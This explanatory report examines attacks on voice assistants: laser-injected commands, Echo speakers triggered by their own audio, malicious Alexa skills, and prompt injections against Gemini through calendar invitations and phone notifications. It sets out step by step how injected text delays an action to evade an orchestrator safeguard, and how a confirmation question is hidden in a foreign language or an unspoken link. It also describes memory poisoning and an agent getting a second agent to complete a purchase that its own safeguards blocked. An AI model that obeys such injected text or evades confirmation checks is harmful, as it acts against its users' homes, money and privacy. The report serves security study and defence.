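In a laser attack, the attacker varies the beam's brightness to follow the waveform of a recorded command. When the light enters the microphone's opening, the microphone produces an electrical signal of the same shape. Sugawara's team first tried a steady 1 kHz tone, which the microphone reproduced without noticeable distortion, and then found that the effect covered the whole audible range.

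To find out why microphones respond to light, the researchers opened one and aimed a fine beam at one part at a time. The chip that amplifies the signal responded most strongly. Light creates a small current in the chip, and the circuit processes it like a signal from the membrane. Covering the chip with opaque epoxy stopped this, but light on the membrane still produced a signal, probably by making the membrane vibrate.

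A laser command arrives as a nearly clean copy of the voice signal v. Unlike an ultrasonic command, it does not depend on the microphone squaring its input, so a detector that looks for the distortion v² would find little of it.

### Across a street and through a window

The researchers tested 17 devices with four commands, which asked for the time, set the volume to zero, ordered a laser pointer and opened a garage door. They counted an attack as successful only if the device recognised every word of all four commands three times in a row. They left out the purchase command for Facebook's own assistant because it never recognised the word "laser".

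They used lasers of two strengths, 5 milliwatts (mW) and 60 mW. The weaker was at the US legal limit for a consumer laser pointer. The stronger was above the limit but easy to get, since some pointers the team bought online as 5 mW products emitted up to 1,000 mW. The table gives the greatest distance at which the attack worked on some of the devices. A plus sign means it still worked at the end of the corridor.

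| Device | Assistant | 5 mW laser | 60 mW laser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Home | Google Assistant | 110 m+ | 50 m+ |
| Echo Plus, first generation | Alexa | 110 m+ | 50 m+ |
| EcoBee 4 thermostat | Alexa | 70 m | 50 m+ |
| Echo Dot, third generation | Alexa | not tested | 50 m+ |
| Google Home Mini | Google Assistant | not tested | 20 m |
| iPhone XR | Siri | not tested | 10 m |
| Galaxy S9 | Google Assistant | not tested | 5 m |

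These distances come from a quiet corridor, with the microphone facing the beam. In a more realistic test, the team put a Google Home upright on a fourth-floor window sill and aimed the weaker laser at it from a bell tower 75 metres away. The commands worked through closed double glazing, although wind shook the beam. The paper doesn't give the number of attempts.

The team also built a version from parts costing roughly $350, not counting the laptop or the telephoto lens. It worked at 15 metres without the lens and 110 metres with it.

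The attacker has to see the device and hit a small opening, which is much harder with a phone that someone is carrying than with a speaker on a window sill. A thick fabric cover might also block the light. A wider beam makes aiming easier but spreads too quickly to work at long range. The team used one to control a Google Home from 10 metres.

The wider beam also weakens one of the defences that Sugawara and colleagues propose. Sound reaches all of a speaker's microphones, but a narrow laser reaches only one, so the speaker could reject a command that only one microphone picked up. A beam that covers the whole speaker could defeat this check. An opaque barrier inside the microphone would be harder to bypass, because it blocks a straight beam of light while sound bends around it.

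### Locks, garages and cars

By default, the smart speakers in the study obeyed any voice. Google Home and Alexa speakers had voice recognition to personalise the service. When the researchers turned it on, the speakers refused purchases by strangers but still let them unlock doors. The team presumes that the speakers refused purchases because they couldn't identify which account to charge.

Phones and tablets checked the speaker's voice, but only for the wake word. The researchers enrolled one woman's voice on four devices and tried the 18 English voices of an online speech generator. For each device they found a synthetic voice that passed the check, and a man's voice could then give the command. One enrolled voice is too few to estimate how often this would work with other owners' voices.

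The protection of linked devices depended on who made them and on the exact command:

- **Front door.** An August Smart Lock Pro required a spoken PIN to unlock. So did a Ring alarm before it would switch off.
- **Garage.** The assistant-enabled garage door opener that the team cites needed no PIN, so an attacker who couldn't open the front door might still get in through the garage.
- **Tesla Model S.** An add-on that Tesla did not make could locate the car, unlock its doors and boot, and control charging and heating, all without a PIN. It could not start the car unless the key was nearby.
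- **Ford.** The company's own add-on asked for a PIN before unlocking the doors or starting the engine, but allowed unlimited guesses. The researchers opened the doors and started the engine, which stopped as soon as they shifted out of "Park".

The paper describes these tests as voice commands and does not specify which ones used the laser. This should make little difference, because the assistant passes on the same request however the command reached it.

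### Guessing a spoken PIN

August accepted codes of one to six digits and didn't limit wrong guesses or impose a delay between them. Google Assistant relied on the makers of linked devices to check PINs, so the speaker didn't impose a limit either. Sugawara and colleagues wrote a program that spoke one code after another to a Google Home. After each wrong guess, the speaker announced the error and asked for another code. Each attempt took about 13 seconds.

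A four-digit code has 10⁴ = 10,000 possibilities, so trying all of them takes

10,000 × 13 seconds = 130,000 seconds ≈ 36 hours

On average, the right code comes up halfway through, after about 18 hours. The team tested this with three-digit and four-digit codes, and the door unlocked when the program reached the right one.

Alexa allowed three wrong attempts and then required the owner to use the phone app. Against a randomly chosen four-digit code, the chance of success before the lockout is

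3 / 10,000 = 0.03%

The table applies the same arithmetic to other lengths, assuming that every attempt takes 13 seconds.

| Digits | Trying every code | Average time to the right code | Chance within three guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 minutes | 1 minute | 30% |
| 3 | 3.6 hours | 1.8 hours | 0.3% |
| 4 | 36 hours | 18 hours | 0.03% |
| 6 | 150 days | 75 days | 0.0003% |

Delaying guesses would help less than limiting their number. If the lock waited a minute after every wrong guess, a four-digit search would take at most eight and a half days, short enough to finish during many holidays. The search needs an empty house or a speaker too quiet to be noticed, but the attacker can begin by turning down the volume.

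The 0.03% figure assumes that the owner picked the code at random. Many people choose a birthday or 1234, and three well-chosen guesses would then have a better chance. A limit on guesses also doesn't help if the attacker has overheard the code. The owner has to say it aloud, and if the same PIN protects several commands, an eavesdropper has more chances to hear it.

The researchers told the companies about their findings before publishing them in November 2019. Their slides for *Light Commands*, a 2020 talk at the security conference Black Hat, list stronger authentication and protections against PIN guessing among the changes since then. In the slides, the researchers also warned that some linked devices still acted without any security check and that an attacker still needed to reach only one microphone.

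### An Echo that obeys its own loudspeaker

An Echo listens for its wake word while it plays music. Esposito and colleagues found that it also responded to the wake word in its own audio, so anyone who controlled that audio could give it commands. They describe two ways to do this.

The first method uses Bluetooth. Someone in the room tells the Echo to pair with a phone or laptop. Pairing took 25 seconds on average and required no PIN. The phone or laptop can reconnect days later without pairing again. In three volunteers' homes, the team reconnected from outside and gave commands, in two cases from 8 metres away through two walls.

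The second uses a skill, Amazon's name for an Alexa add-on. The skill plays an internet radio station that the attacker controls and can use to send commands to many Echos at once from anywhere. But the owner has to open the skill first, perhaps because its name sounds like another skill's. At the time of the tests, developers could offer radio skills only in the United States.

As in NUIT's self-attacks, the drop in volume after the wake word made the rest of the attacker's command harder to hear. Short commands often worked, but none of the best synthetic voices could get the Echo to dial a full telephone number. The researchers then found a bug that kept the volume up. When they used it with their best voice, the Echo dialled the number in more than 90% of attempts when it stood among other objects, which reflected the sound back to it, but in no more than 40% when it stood next to a wall.

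The team used the bug to test actions and placed 11 calls in 15 attempts. It turned off the lights 14 times out of 15 and changed a linked Google calendar 8 times out of 9. All five purchases went through, although one was for the wrong product. A method that works only 60% of the time could also succeed in five out of five attempts, so the result shows that purchases are possible but doesn't give a reliable success rate.

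The bug worked only over Bluetooth, so the radio route, which could reach the most homes, would probably have done worse on long commands. The paper's abstract gives a 99% success rate for commands, but its conclusion limits this figure to an Echo with several objects close by.

Everyone in the same room heard the commands, but people at least 7 metres away in a non-adjacent room did not. To make the attack less obvious, the team tried songs generated with the published *Devil's Whisper* tools. At best, 2% of the songs delivered a complete command, and those worked only about 15% of the time when replayed. An attacker would do better to use ordinary speech while the owner is asleep or out.

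Amazon emails the customer about a purchase, so the owner can discover it later and cancel it. A phone call is harder to undo, because the person at the other end can listen to the room as soon as the call connects. The Echo shows a green light during a call, but only 27% of the 18 owners in the team's survey knew what the light meant.

### A skill that keeps listening

An attacker can also use a forged command to open a second skill that impersonates Alexa. Alexa normally closes a skill if the user does not answer within eight seconds. Esposito and colleagues kept theirs open by making it reply with silence. Amazon limited each pause to ten seconds, but the team could string together more than 400 of them, for over an hour of silence.

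During that silence, the skill received almost anything the owner said after the wake word, including requests for other skills. It sent the words to the attacker's server, which asked the real Alexa the same question and returned the answer for the skill to read out. The attacker thus got a record of the request while the owner heard a plausible reply. The skill could also ask for a PIN, so the attacker would not have to guess it.

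In the three homes, the skill captured all 41 requests. Every participant noticed that the Echo was slow and blamed a bug. One restarted the device after seeing its light blink. The participants were using the researchers' Echo in what they believed was a usability test, so they may have tolerated more odd behaviour than they would from their own device.

Amazon reviewed skills before listing them, but a skill's code runs on a server outside Alexa, and its developer could change the code after approval. Other teams had already demonstrated malicious skills. The security company Checkmarx built one that let an attacker listen in through an Echo, and Amazon fixed the problem, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon has fixed a bug that allowed hackers to listen in*. In 2019 the security firm SR Labs demonstrated a skill that could trick people into revealing their passwords. BGR's *Can Your Amazon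 Alexa Devices Be Hacked?* reports the firm's claim that Amazon had not fixed this six weeks after learning of it.

### What Amazon changed

Esposito and colleagues reported the weaknesses to Amazon in January 2021, and Amazon rated them medium severity. In March 2022 the company told the security news site Threatpost that it had fixed the problem of skills using long silences to wake the device. It also said it monitors skills already on sale and blocks or deactivates malicious ones.

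Amazon's statement does not mention Bluetooth or the volume bug. CXSecurity's *Vulnerability CVE-2022-25809* (2022), a public record of the flaw, lists both a malicious skill and a paired Bluetooth device as attack routes. Tom's Guide's *Amazon Echo security loophole exploited to make them hack themselves* says Amazon closed the radio route too, and suggests the skill fix also stopped the Bluetooth attack because that attack relied on skills. In the original paper, though, the Bluetooth attack needed no skill, so it is unclear whether Amazon closed that route in 2022.

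### Access and missing checks

A laser attacker can work from outside the home but needs a clear view of the microphone. A Bluetooth attacker needs less than half a minute alone with the Echo and must later come within Bluetooth range, which a guest, a neighbour or a former partner could easily do. John Bambenek of the security company Netenrich told Threatpost that people in domestic violence situations are most at risk. An attack through a radio skill requires no visit, but the victim has to open that skill.

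The two attacks would need different fixes at the microphone. Blocking light could stop a laser and filtering out the Echo's own output could stop commands played through its loudspeaker, but neither fix would stop the other attack. Checks made just before an action could work against both, so the table compares the ones the researchers encountered.

| Action | Study | Check before the action | Outcome |
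|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a front door | Sugawara and colleagues | Spoken PIN, unlimited guesses | Unlocked at the right code |
| Open a garage door | Sugawara and colleagues | None | Possible without a PIN |
| Unlock a Tesla | Sugawara and colleagues | None | Unlocked |
| Drive a Tesla away | Sugawara and colleagues | Key nearby | Car did not start |
| Drive a Ford away | Sugawara and colleagues | Spoken PIN, then a further check in the car | Engine started, then stopped |
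| Call a number | Esposito and colleagues | Spoken "yes" | 11 of 15 |
| Buy a product | Esposito and colleagues | Spoken "yes" | 5 of 5 |
| Turn off lights | Esposito and colleagues | Sometimes a spoken "yes" | 14 of 15 |
| Change a calendar | Esposito and colleagues | Sometimes a spoken "yes" | 8 of 9 |

Alexa's request for a "yes" protects against misheard commands, but an attacker can play a recorded "yes" a few seconds after the first command. A PIN is better because the attacker has to know or guess it, though without a limit on attempts it only delays the attack. The checks inside the cars, which did not depend on anything spoken to the assistant, prevented the researchers from driving either car away but did not protect anything left inside an unlocked car.

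Esposito's team lists door locks among the devices at risk but tested only lights, so its results don't show that an Echo could have unlocked a door by playing a command through its own speaker.

### Advertisements and accidental orders

In April 2017 Burger King broadcast a 15-second television advertisement that ended with an actor saying Google's wake phrase and asking about the Whopper burger. Viewers' Google Home speakers began reading out the Whopper's Wikipedia page. According to *Watching Burger King’s Newest Ad Puts Your Privacy in Jeopardy* (Price, 2017), the company had recently filled the page with advertising copy, and pranksters then edited it to add less appetising ingredients.

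Google stopped the activations in less than three hours, according to NDTV's *Burger King's Whopper Ad Triggered Google Home Before Google Pulled the Plug*. Android Authority's *Burger King's new TV ad deliberately activates Google Home and Assistant* (2017) reports that the speakers still answered when a person asked the same question, so Google had presumably blocked the recording and not the words. Burger King evaded the block the same evening with slightly different versions of the advertisement. Blocking known recordings may stop an accident from recurring, but it does little against someone who can make a new recording.

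Price, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, argued that Burger King had hacked Google Home. The company did give the speakers commands their owners did not want, but anyone in the room could hear the commands, and the speakers only read out a web page.

A better-known story from January 2017 is less certain. A six-year-old girl in Texas had ordered a dollhouse and four pounds of cookies through her family's Echo. When a San Diego television station covered the story, the presenter said, "Alexa ordered me a dollhouse." Fortune (2017) reported the station's claim that viewers' Echos had placed orders too. ABC7 Chicago's *News report on accidental Amazon Alexa order sets off viewer devices* (2017) says only that the devices tried to place orders. iTech Post's *Alexa Went On A Dollhouse Shopping Spree* (2017), which is in the AI Incident Database, says that some viewers lost $160.

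The fact-checking site Snopes (2017) could not confirm any of these orders and pointed out that viewers would have had to answer "yes" before Alexa bought anything. According to Gizmodo, voice ordering was on by default at the time and a confirmation code was optional. The broadcast may well have woken some Echos, but it did not include the "yes" needed to complete a purchase. An attacker could have added it to the recording, as Esposito's team later did.

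Assistants can also make such mistakes without a broadcast. BGR describes a woman who reported in 2018 that Alexa had sent a voice message to one of her contacts. Amazon said Alexa had misheard the conversation as its wake word and an instruction to send a message.

### No confirmed attack on a consumer

None of these studies or news reports describes a confirmed case in which someone used inaudible or adversarial sound to harm a consumer. Burger King acted deliberately but used plain speech, and the San Diego and voice-message incidents were accidents. Evidence about malicious skills is limited, but Esposito and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 90,000 skills, published in 2021, which found no systematic use of deceptively similar names to catch other skills' users.

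The lack of a known case is better evidence against large attacks than against small ones. If a hidden command in a popular video made thousands of speakers order the same product, customers would complain and the company would see the pattern. The Burger King advertisement drew attention within hours.

An attack on one household could easily go unrecognised. A victim who came home to an open garage might blame a forgetful relative, as participants in Esposito's study blamed a bug. The Alexa or Google account may keep a transcript of the forged command, and Sugawara's team used such logs to check its results. But a logged "open the garage door" looks the same whether the owner said it or an attacker sent it by laser from across the street.

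## Gemini: calendar invitations and notifications that operate a home

An attacker who uses a laser to open a garage has to forge the owner's command, but if the assistant also reads the owner's mail, calendar and messages, the attacker can write to the owner instead. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, used calendar invitations to make Google's Gemini turn on a boiler, switch lights and open windows. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), from SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, describes a later attack through phone notifications, in which Gemini treated the owner's "yes" as approval for an action that the owner had never heard it propose.

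Like AudioHijack, both attacks are prompt injections, but their instructions are ordinary written sentences. The attacker needs no access to the model's parameters and no equipment beyond a phone or laptop.

### From an invitation to an open window

Gemini divides its work among programs called agents. One handles the calendar, another operates home devices and another controls functions of the phone. A language model called the orchestrator talks to the user, decides which agent to start and receives what each agent returns. The attack on the window went through this system in five steps:

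1. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions for Gemini in its title. This takes only the victim's email address.
2. Google Calendar adds the event.
3. The victim asks Gemini what is coming up. The calendar agent fetches the titles and returns them all to the orchestrator, including the attacker's.
4. Part of the attacker's title passes for an instruction from the user. It tells the orchestrator to do nothing yet, and to open the window when the user next makes a routine reply.
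5. The victim thanks Gemini. The orchestrator starts the home agent, and the window opens.

The attackers added the delay to get around a safeguard. Google let only the orchestrator start agents, so text in a calendar entry could not make the calendar agent call the home agent directly. But the orchestrator needed the calendar agent's output to answer the user, and that output included the attackers' instruction. Delaying the action until the next reply meant that the home agent started in a new turn of the conversation, which the user had begun. According to WIRED's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025), the independent researcher Johann Rehberger had demonstrated such delayed actions against Gemini in February 2024 and again a year later.

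How easily a stranger could do this depends on the second step, because Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds. Andy Wen, who manages security products for Google Workspace, told WIRED that the researchers had changed the default settings. They replied that some of their attacks had used email subjects or document titles. That answers his objection for those attacks, but in the paper the instructions for the window, the boiler and the lights all arrived by calendar. The known-senders setting would be less of an obstacle to a former partner or a colleague, whose address the calendar may already recognise.

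It is also unclear whether the attack opened windows or only shutters. The paper refers to windows, but WIRED describes a demonstration in a Tel Aviv apartment in which the shutters on four windows rolled up. Raising a shutter lets people see inside but doesn't necessarily give a burglar a way in.

### Fourteen harms and their ratings

Nassi and colleagues adapted a risk assessment method from the car industry and applied it to 14 kinds of harm:

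| Risk | Harm |
|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user, opening windows, stealing emails, spreading a worm from one user to the next |
| Very high | Stealing details of meetings, phishing |
| High | Abusive speech, turning on the boiler, switching lights, locating the user |
| Medium | Spam, deleting or adding calendar events, downloading a file to the phone |
| Low | Planting false information in Gemini's long-term memory |

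Each rating combines impact with likelihood. For impact, the researchers used the most severe of four kinds of damage: financial, operational, safety and privacy. They rated the open window critical because someone could photograph the resident through it, and rated the danger of burglary one level lower.

For likelihood, they averaged six marks from 0 to 3, with higher marks for an easier attack. The marks cover equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and what the user has to do. For nearly all the attacks, this gives

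(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". The label describes how easy the attack is to attempt. None of the six marks measures how often Gemini obeys the hidden text, and the paper reports demonstrations without success rates.

The paper also says that 73% of the threats are high risk or worse, but its list rates 10 of the 14 that way, or 71%. It claims to demonstrate all 14 but describes no separate experiment for three of them. Phishing would reuse the link from the spam attack, the worm would extend the email theft, and for false memories the paper cites Rehberger's earlier work. The attacks that opened other apps, such as the one that streamed video through Zoom, worked only on Android.

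### Google's first set of fixes

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. In a statement dated 26 June, Google said it had added more requests for confirmation before sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers, models trained to spot malicious instructions. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) explains that the classifiers filter such instructions out of emails and files before Gemini answers. Google also surrounds the content of these emails and files with reminders to Gemini to follow only the user's request, and tells users when it blocks something.

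Google called the attacks theoretical in its statement, although the researchers had recorded them working on their own accounts. The company said it had tested its fixes against the original prompts and many variations.

### A "yes" to a question nobody heard

SafeBreach's second attack used notifications. On Android, Gemini can read out a phone's incoming messages, so anyone who can send the owner a WhatsApp message, a text or a Slack alert can get their own words into the model's input.

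Gemini now refused every time a hidden instruction told it to open the window after a later "yes" or "thanks", a method that had worked before. But when the injected text made Gemini openly ask whether to open the window, and the user said yes, the window opened. SafeBreach concluded from trial and error, not from a description by Google, that a security check was probably comparing the user's last words with Gemini's last output to see whether the "yes" made sense as permission.

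The attacker therefore had to get the question into Gemini's output without the user taking it in. SafeBreach found two ways to do this. One was to have Gemini ask about the window in a language the user didn't speak, and then ask a harmless question in English. The user would probably dismiss the strange phrase as a glitch and answer the English question.

The other way relied on Gemini's text-to-speech, which did not read out a link hidden behind clickable text. SafeBreach used the question about the window as the text of such a link, so it appeared on the screen but not in the speech. The user heard only a harmless question and said yes. SafeBreach then combined the two methods by putting the foreign-language question inside the link, so that even someone who glanced at the screen would find it hard to understand.

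Voice makes this easier in two ways. Gemini opens the microphone after asking a question aloud, which prompts the user to reply. People also tend to have messages read to them when they can't look at the phone, such as while driving. But SafeBreach reports no trial with unsuspecting users, so nobody knows how many would say yes after hearing an unexplained sentence in Chinese. The silent link doesn't require users to overlook anything they hear.

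With these methods, SafeBreach regained control of windows, lights and a boiler, and again made a phone join a Zoom meeting and stream video. The Zoom attack required Gemini to open a web address that Google considered safe and that redirected to the app. SafeBreach simulated the redirect by changing a setting on its test phone.

Some of the harms were new. Gemini stored a false name for the user in its long-term memory and scheduled a daily task to read the user's recent messages. The memory belongs to the user's Google account, so a message to a phone could affect what Gemini does on a tablet or a smart speaker. SafeBreach also made Gemini announce invented messages from real contacts. The attacker didn't need to know the contacts' names, because Gemini could take one from the phone's other notifications. This attack works without a tool call or a "yes" from the user, as long as the user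 trusts the voice reading the message.

### Where consent breaks down

A user consents to a voice assistant's request only if they hear and understand the question that the model wrote. When the question was in a foreign language, the loudspeaker played it but the listener did not understand it. With the silent link, the loudspeaker did not play everything that the model had written. If SafeBreach is right about the security check, the check examined only the written text, which was in order.

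Voice matching would not have helped, because the owner gave the "yes", whereas Esposito's team had to play a recorded one to an Echo. The attack also leaves better evidence than a forged command, because the hidden question stays in the conversation, where someone could find it later.

The check could examine only the text that the assistant speaks. That would close the gap created by the link but not the one created by the foreign language. Requiring the user to name the action would close both, since a driver who means "yes, I'm still here" would not say "open the window". But this is not how people like to talk to assistants. GoogleWatchBlog's *Smart Home* (2026) reports that a November 2026 update for Google's home speakers fixed a fault that made Gemini lose track of follow-ups such as "turn it back on". Owners benefit when an assistant uses the preceding conversation to interpret a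 short reply, but the attackers exploited the same ability.

### Dates, known use and other assistants

| | Calendar invitations | Notifications |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Google | 22 February 2025 | 17 August 2025 |
| Google says fixes are in place | 26 June 2025 | 14 November 2025 |
| Publication | August 2025 | 3 June 2026 |

Neither attack is known to have harmed anyone outside the experiments. Wen told WIRED that no malicious hackers had exploited the calendar weakness, and that prompt injection in the real world was "exceedingly rare" in 2025. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* says researchers found no evidence of real attacks through notifications. Google's statement is stronger evidence, because the company can search its own records, while outside researchers can't see what happens on other people's phones. But Google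 has an interest in reporting no attacks, and no independent check of its statement appears to be public.

There is less evidence on other assistants. BGR reported in 2026 that there were no widely known, unpatched ways to take over a current Alexa device remotely, but that finding does not show whether a hidden instruction in a message could mislead Alexa+. Testing for that risk will matter more as Alexa+ gains access to more services. Digital Trends' *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful* describes preview tools that let outside companies connect their services to it and let customers pay with a saved Amazon payment method.

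Nassi and colleagues expect future attacks that need no action from the user. They give the example of Apple Intelligence, which they did not test. It summarises incoming notifications automatically, so its model processes a stranger's text before the owner has asked for anything.

### Filtering out the instructions

Google says improved classifiers stopped the notification attacks, and no later bypass appears to be public. The classifiers run on Google's servers, so the company could protect every user without waiting for phone updates.

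The earlier classifiers did less well. Google said in June 2025 that they were in place, and within two months SafeBreach reported injections that got past them. A classifier learns from examples, so it can miss an attack that looks different enough from them. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* describes a similar problem in OpenAI's Atlas, a web browser with a built-in AI agent. The security firm Zenity used hidden text on a web page to make Atlas message all of a user's WhatsApp contacts, getting around filters designed to catch threats in English.

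In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". His team at Google continually collects new attacks, generates variations on them, retrains the classifiers on some of the variations and tests them on the rest. Until the retraining is finished, the team can block a specific attack with a simple rule. Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often, but gives no success rates, so outsiders can't tell how often they still work.

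Variations on known attacks are also easier to defend against than attacks by an opponent who studies the defence and adapts. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a paper by Google DeepMind's security researchers, describes continuously running adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini. These attacks more closely resemble what SafeBreach did by hand.

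### Asking the user

When Gemini asks for approval before acting, a user can refuse an unexpected action without recognising the attack. In Google's example, Gemini responds to a request to delete all of Saturday's events by listing them and waiting for approval. The payment notices recommended against voice backdoors offer the same protection.

In SafeBreach's tests, checking whether a reply made sense as permission stopped every simple delayed attack, which the original system had let through. The check failed once the attacker could write the confirmation question. A stronger version would have ordinary software write the question, speak it in the user's language and accept only the reply that came immediately after it. Neither study tested such a design.

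Nassi and colleagues also suggest a countdown with a cancel button before an action, and a notice afterwards with a button to reverse it. They recommend the countdown only as a last resort, because it relies on the user to stop the attack. It would be little help to a driver who isn't looking at the phone. The reversal button can close a window that an attack has opened, but it can't undo the theft of an email.

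### Limiting what a message can set off

Another approach is to limit what the assistant can do when text it reads misleads the model. Nassi and colleagues propose that once an assistant has read material from outside, such as an invitation, it should not be able to start another agent without the user's approval. This rule applies however cleverly the attacker writes, but it requires a sound way of asking for approval, and the user may again not hear the question.

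They also propose processing each request twice, once with the outside material and once without it. If the user says "thanks" and the assistant would open the window only when the invitation is included, the invitation must be the cause, and the assistant should ask before acting. But some legitimate requests also depend on outside material, so "Turn on the heating if my last meeting ends before five" would trigger the same warning.

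The researchers estimate that these measures and several others together would reduce the likelihood of an attack from "very likely" to "unlikely". They assume that an attacker would then need a cluster of specialised processors, advanced skills in AI, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. Their marks become

(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 ≈ 1.17

where the limit for "unlikely" is 1.2. The estimate leaves almost no room for error. If the attacker could manage with a laptop, the first mark would go back to 3 and the average would rise to 1.5, or "moderately likely". By the paper's own scale, that would return six of the harms to high risk, including the open window and the stolen emails. SafeBreach got past Google's defences by trial and error, and nothing in its account required a cluster. Google had not necessarily adopted the full set of measures, so this doesn't refute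 the estimate, but it does cast doubt on the assumption about effort.

The strongest limit is one that no approval can override. In September 2026 Google began letting AI agents from other companies control devices in Google Home. According to *Agents At The Door*, those agents can adjust the heating and the lights but can't unlock a door, whatever other permissions they have. A hidden instruction therefore can't make them unlock one, but neither can the owner. A ban on unlocking doors also would not have stopped the shutters from opening in Tel Aviv.

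A limit on one agent may also fail if that agent can ask another for help. In a separate Zenity experiment that Gulf News describes, Atlas put a tablet in the cart of a signed-in Amazon account, but OpenAI's safeguards stopped it from completing the purchase. The researchers then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to buy the tablet, and Rufus did.

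## What Alexa, Google Home and Siri let a voice do

Amazon, Google and Apple have changed what a spoken request can do since researchers first opened doors and bought goods through smart speakers. In 2026, if someone says "unlock the front door", Alexa asks for a spoken PIN, Google's Gemini refuses, and Siri opens the door only if the owner has unlocked an Apple device. Companies often revise their help pages without announcing it, so each rule below has a date where one is known.

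### Unlocking a door

When Amazon introduced voice unlocking, Consumer Reports found that it was off by default. To turn it on, owners had to re-enter their Amazon email address and password in the Alexa app and choose a PIN, which they had to say each time they unlocked the door. Lock makers described much the same procedure in 2026. In June, eufy's *How to unlock the Smart Lock R20 with Alexa or Google Voice Assistant* told customers to set a four-digit PIN, which Alexa asks for after the command. In March, *Alarm.com Skill Interact with locks through Amazon Alexa* listed unlocking as a "secure command", for which users say the code in the same sentence as the command. It is unclear whether Alexa+ requires a PIN for every lock.

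Google's rules depend on which assistant a household uses. Gemini for Home is replacing the older Google Assistant on speakers and displays, and was still in early access in August 2026. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, a household that switches can't switch back.

Google Home's switch to Gemini seems to have removed voice unlocking. In June 2026 the lock maker Nuki told customers that Google Home did not support locking or unlocking by voice, because of the switch and a limitation on actions that need a PIN. But Nuki's instructions still list both commands, and Google's *100 things to try with the new Gemini for Home voice assistant* includes "lock all the doors", so locking may work with some brands and not others.

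The Gemini phone app has a clearer rule. In April 2026 Google stated that the app could not unlock a door or complete any security action that requires a PIN. It opens the Google Home app instead, where the owner can use the on-screen controls. But Gemini can open curtains, blinds and shutters, including the kind that rolled up in the Tel Aviv demonstration.

The older Google Assistant still accepts a spoken code for some locks, according to eufy. In *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, a post on Google's community forum, ElPell asked why Gemini on a Pixel Watch would not open a garage door. A Google community specialist replied that Gemini blocks such actions and suggested switching the watch back to Google Assistant. In 2024 Google already did not allow voice unlocking on one of its own products, the Nest x Yale lock, as a precaution against strangers opening the door by voice.

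As of August 2026, Apple's *Control your home with Siri* tells owners to unlock the device they carry before asking Siri to unlock a door. Siri can lock a door or arm an alarm from anywhere if the home has a hub.

A HomePod speaker has no screen to unlock, so Apple had owners use their phones to approve Siri requests to unlock security accessories. An older report, iDownloadBlog's *Unlocking HomeKit security accessories via Siri on HomePod requires iOS device authentication*, describes approval by face, fingerprint or passcode. The check was apparently still in place in December 2025, when a HomePod mini owner complained in *How can I bypass HomeKit security restriction for hands-free garage entry* (2025) about having to unlock an iPhone every time. In October 2026 Apple gave "Is the front door locked?" as an example of a HomePod request but did not mention unlocking.

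### Alarms, purchases, calls and calendars

The companies' rules are clearest for doors. For several other actions, the best evidence comes from the experiments described earlier, and the table marks those entries as tests. "Unclear" means the companies' documentation does not show what the current rule is.

| Action | Alexa | Google | Siri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door | Off by default; spoken PIN (2026) | Gemini app: refused (April 2026). Google Assistant: spoken code on some locks (June 2026) | iPhone: device must be unlocked (August 2026). HomePod: phone approval for a garage (December 2025) |
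| Disarm an alarm | Spoken PIN on a Ring alarm (2020 tests); now unclear | Gemini app: refused if a PIN is needed (April 2026) | Unclear; arming allowed (August 2026) |
| Buy something | Spoken "yes" (2022 tests); now unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Make a call | Spoken "yes" (2022 tests); now unclear | Speakers can link a communication service (August 2026); checks unclear | HomePod: no phone approval (older guide); now unclear |
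| Send a message | Unclear | Same as for calls | Same as for calls |
| Read a calendar or email | Calendar changes, sometimes after a "yes" (2022 tests); now unclear | Calendar: allowed on speakers (August 2026). Email: unclear | HomePod: optional phone approval for calendar (older guide). Email: unclear |

The default setting is documented for only a few of these actions. Gemini for Home includes control of home devices and calendars in its free service, and everyone in the home can use the assistant as soon as the household switches to it. In January 2026, Google added a way for automations (sets of actions that run by themselves when a condition is met) to arm a security system, but not to disarm one (Google, 2026).

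Apple's setting for protecting personal information on the HomePod used to require approval on the owner's iPhone for notes, reminders and calendar entries, but not for messages or calls, according to Gadget Hacks. This left some of the more harmful actions unprotected, since a forged message can deceive the owner's friends.

Some recent Google features could also make a forged command more useful to an attacker. Gemini can carry out several actions from one sentence, so the attacker needs to get past the wake word only once. With Continued Conversation, which the owner must turn on, the speaker listens for a few more seconds after each answer. Google extended it to guests in April 2026 and said it had improved detection of background talk. In May, Google improved Bluetooth pairing, which a person can start by voice. Esposito's team used the same kind of pairing to control an Echo through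 its own loudspeaker, but it is unclear whether a Google speaker would respond to commands in its own audio.

### How voice matching decides

A common method of voice matching turns the owner's sample phrases into a list of numbers, e, that describes the voice. It turns each new request into another list, x, and calculates how closely the two point in the same direction:

similarity = (e₁x₁ + e₂x₂ + … + eₙxₙ) / (|e| · |x|)

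Here |e| and |x| are the lengths of the arrows that the two lists represent. The similarity is 1 when the arrows point the same way and lower when they diverge. The system accepts the speaker if the similarity reaches a threshold.

The system can accept the wrong person (a false acceptance) or reject the owner (a false rejection). Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, because an owner who has a cold or speaks from across a noisy kitchen will not match the samples perfectly.

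Suppose a system accepts 2% of other voices and rejects the owner 3% of the time. An owner who makes 20 requests a day would be turned away about four times a week. An attacker who tried 30 different synthetic voices, each with an independent 2% chance, would have this chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

These rates are invented, but they show why a low error rate per attempt may not stop someone who can keep trying. Sugawara's team needed only 18 synthetic voices to find a match for each of four devices.

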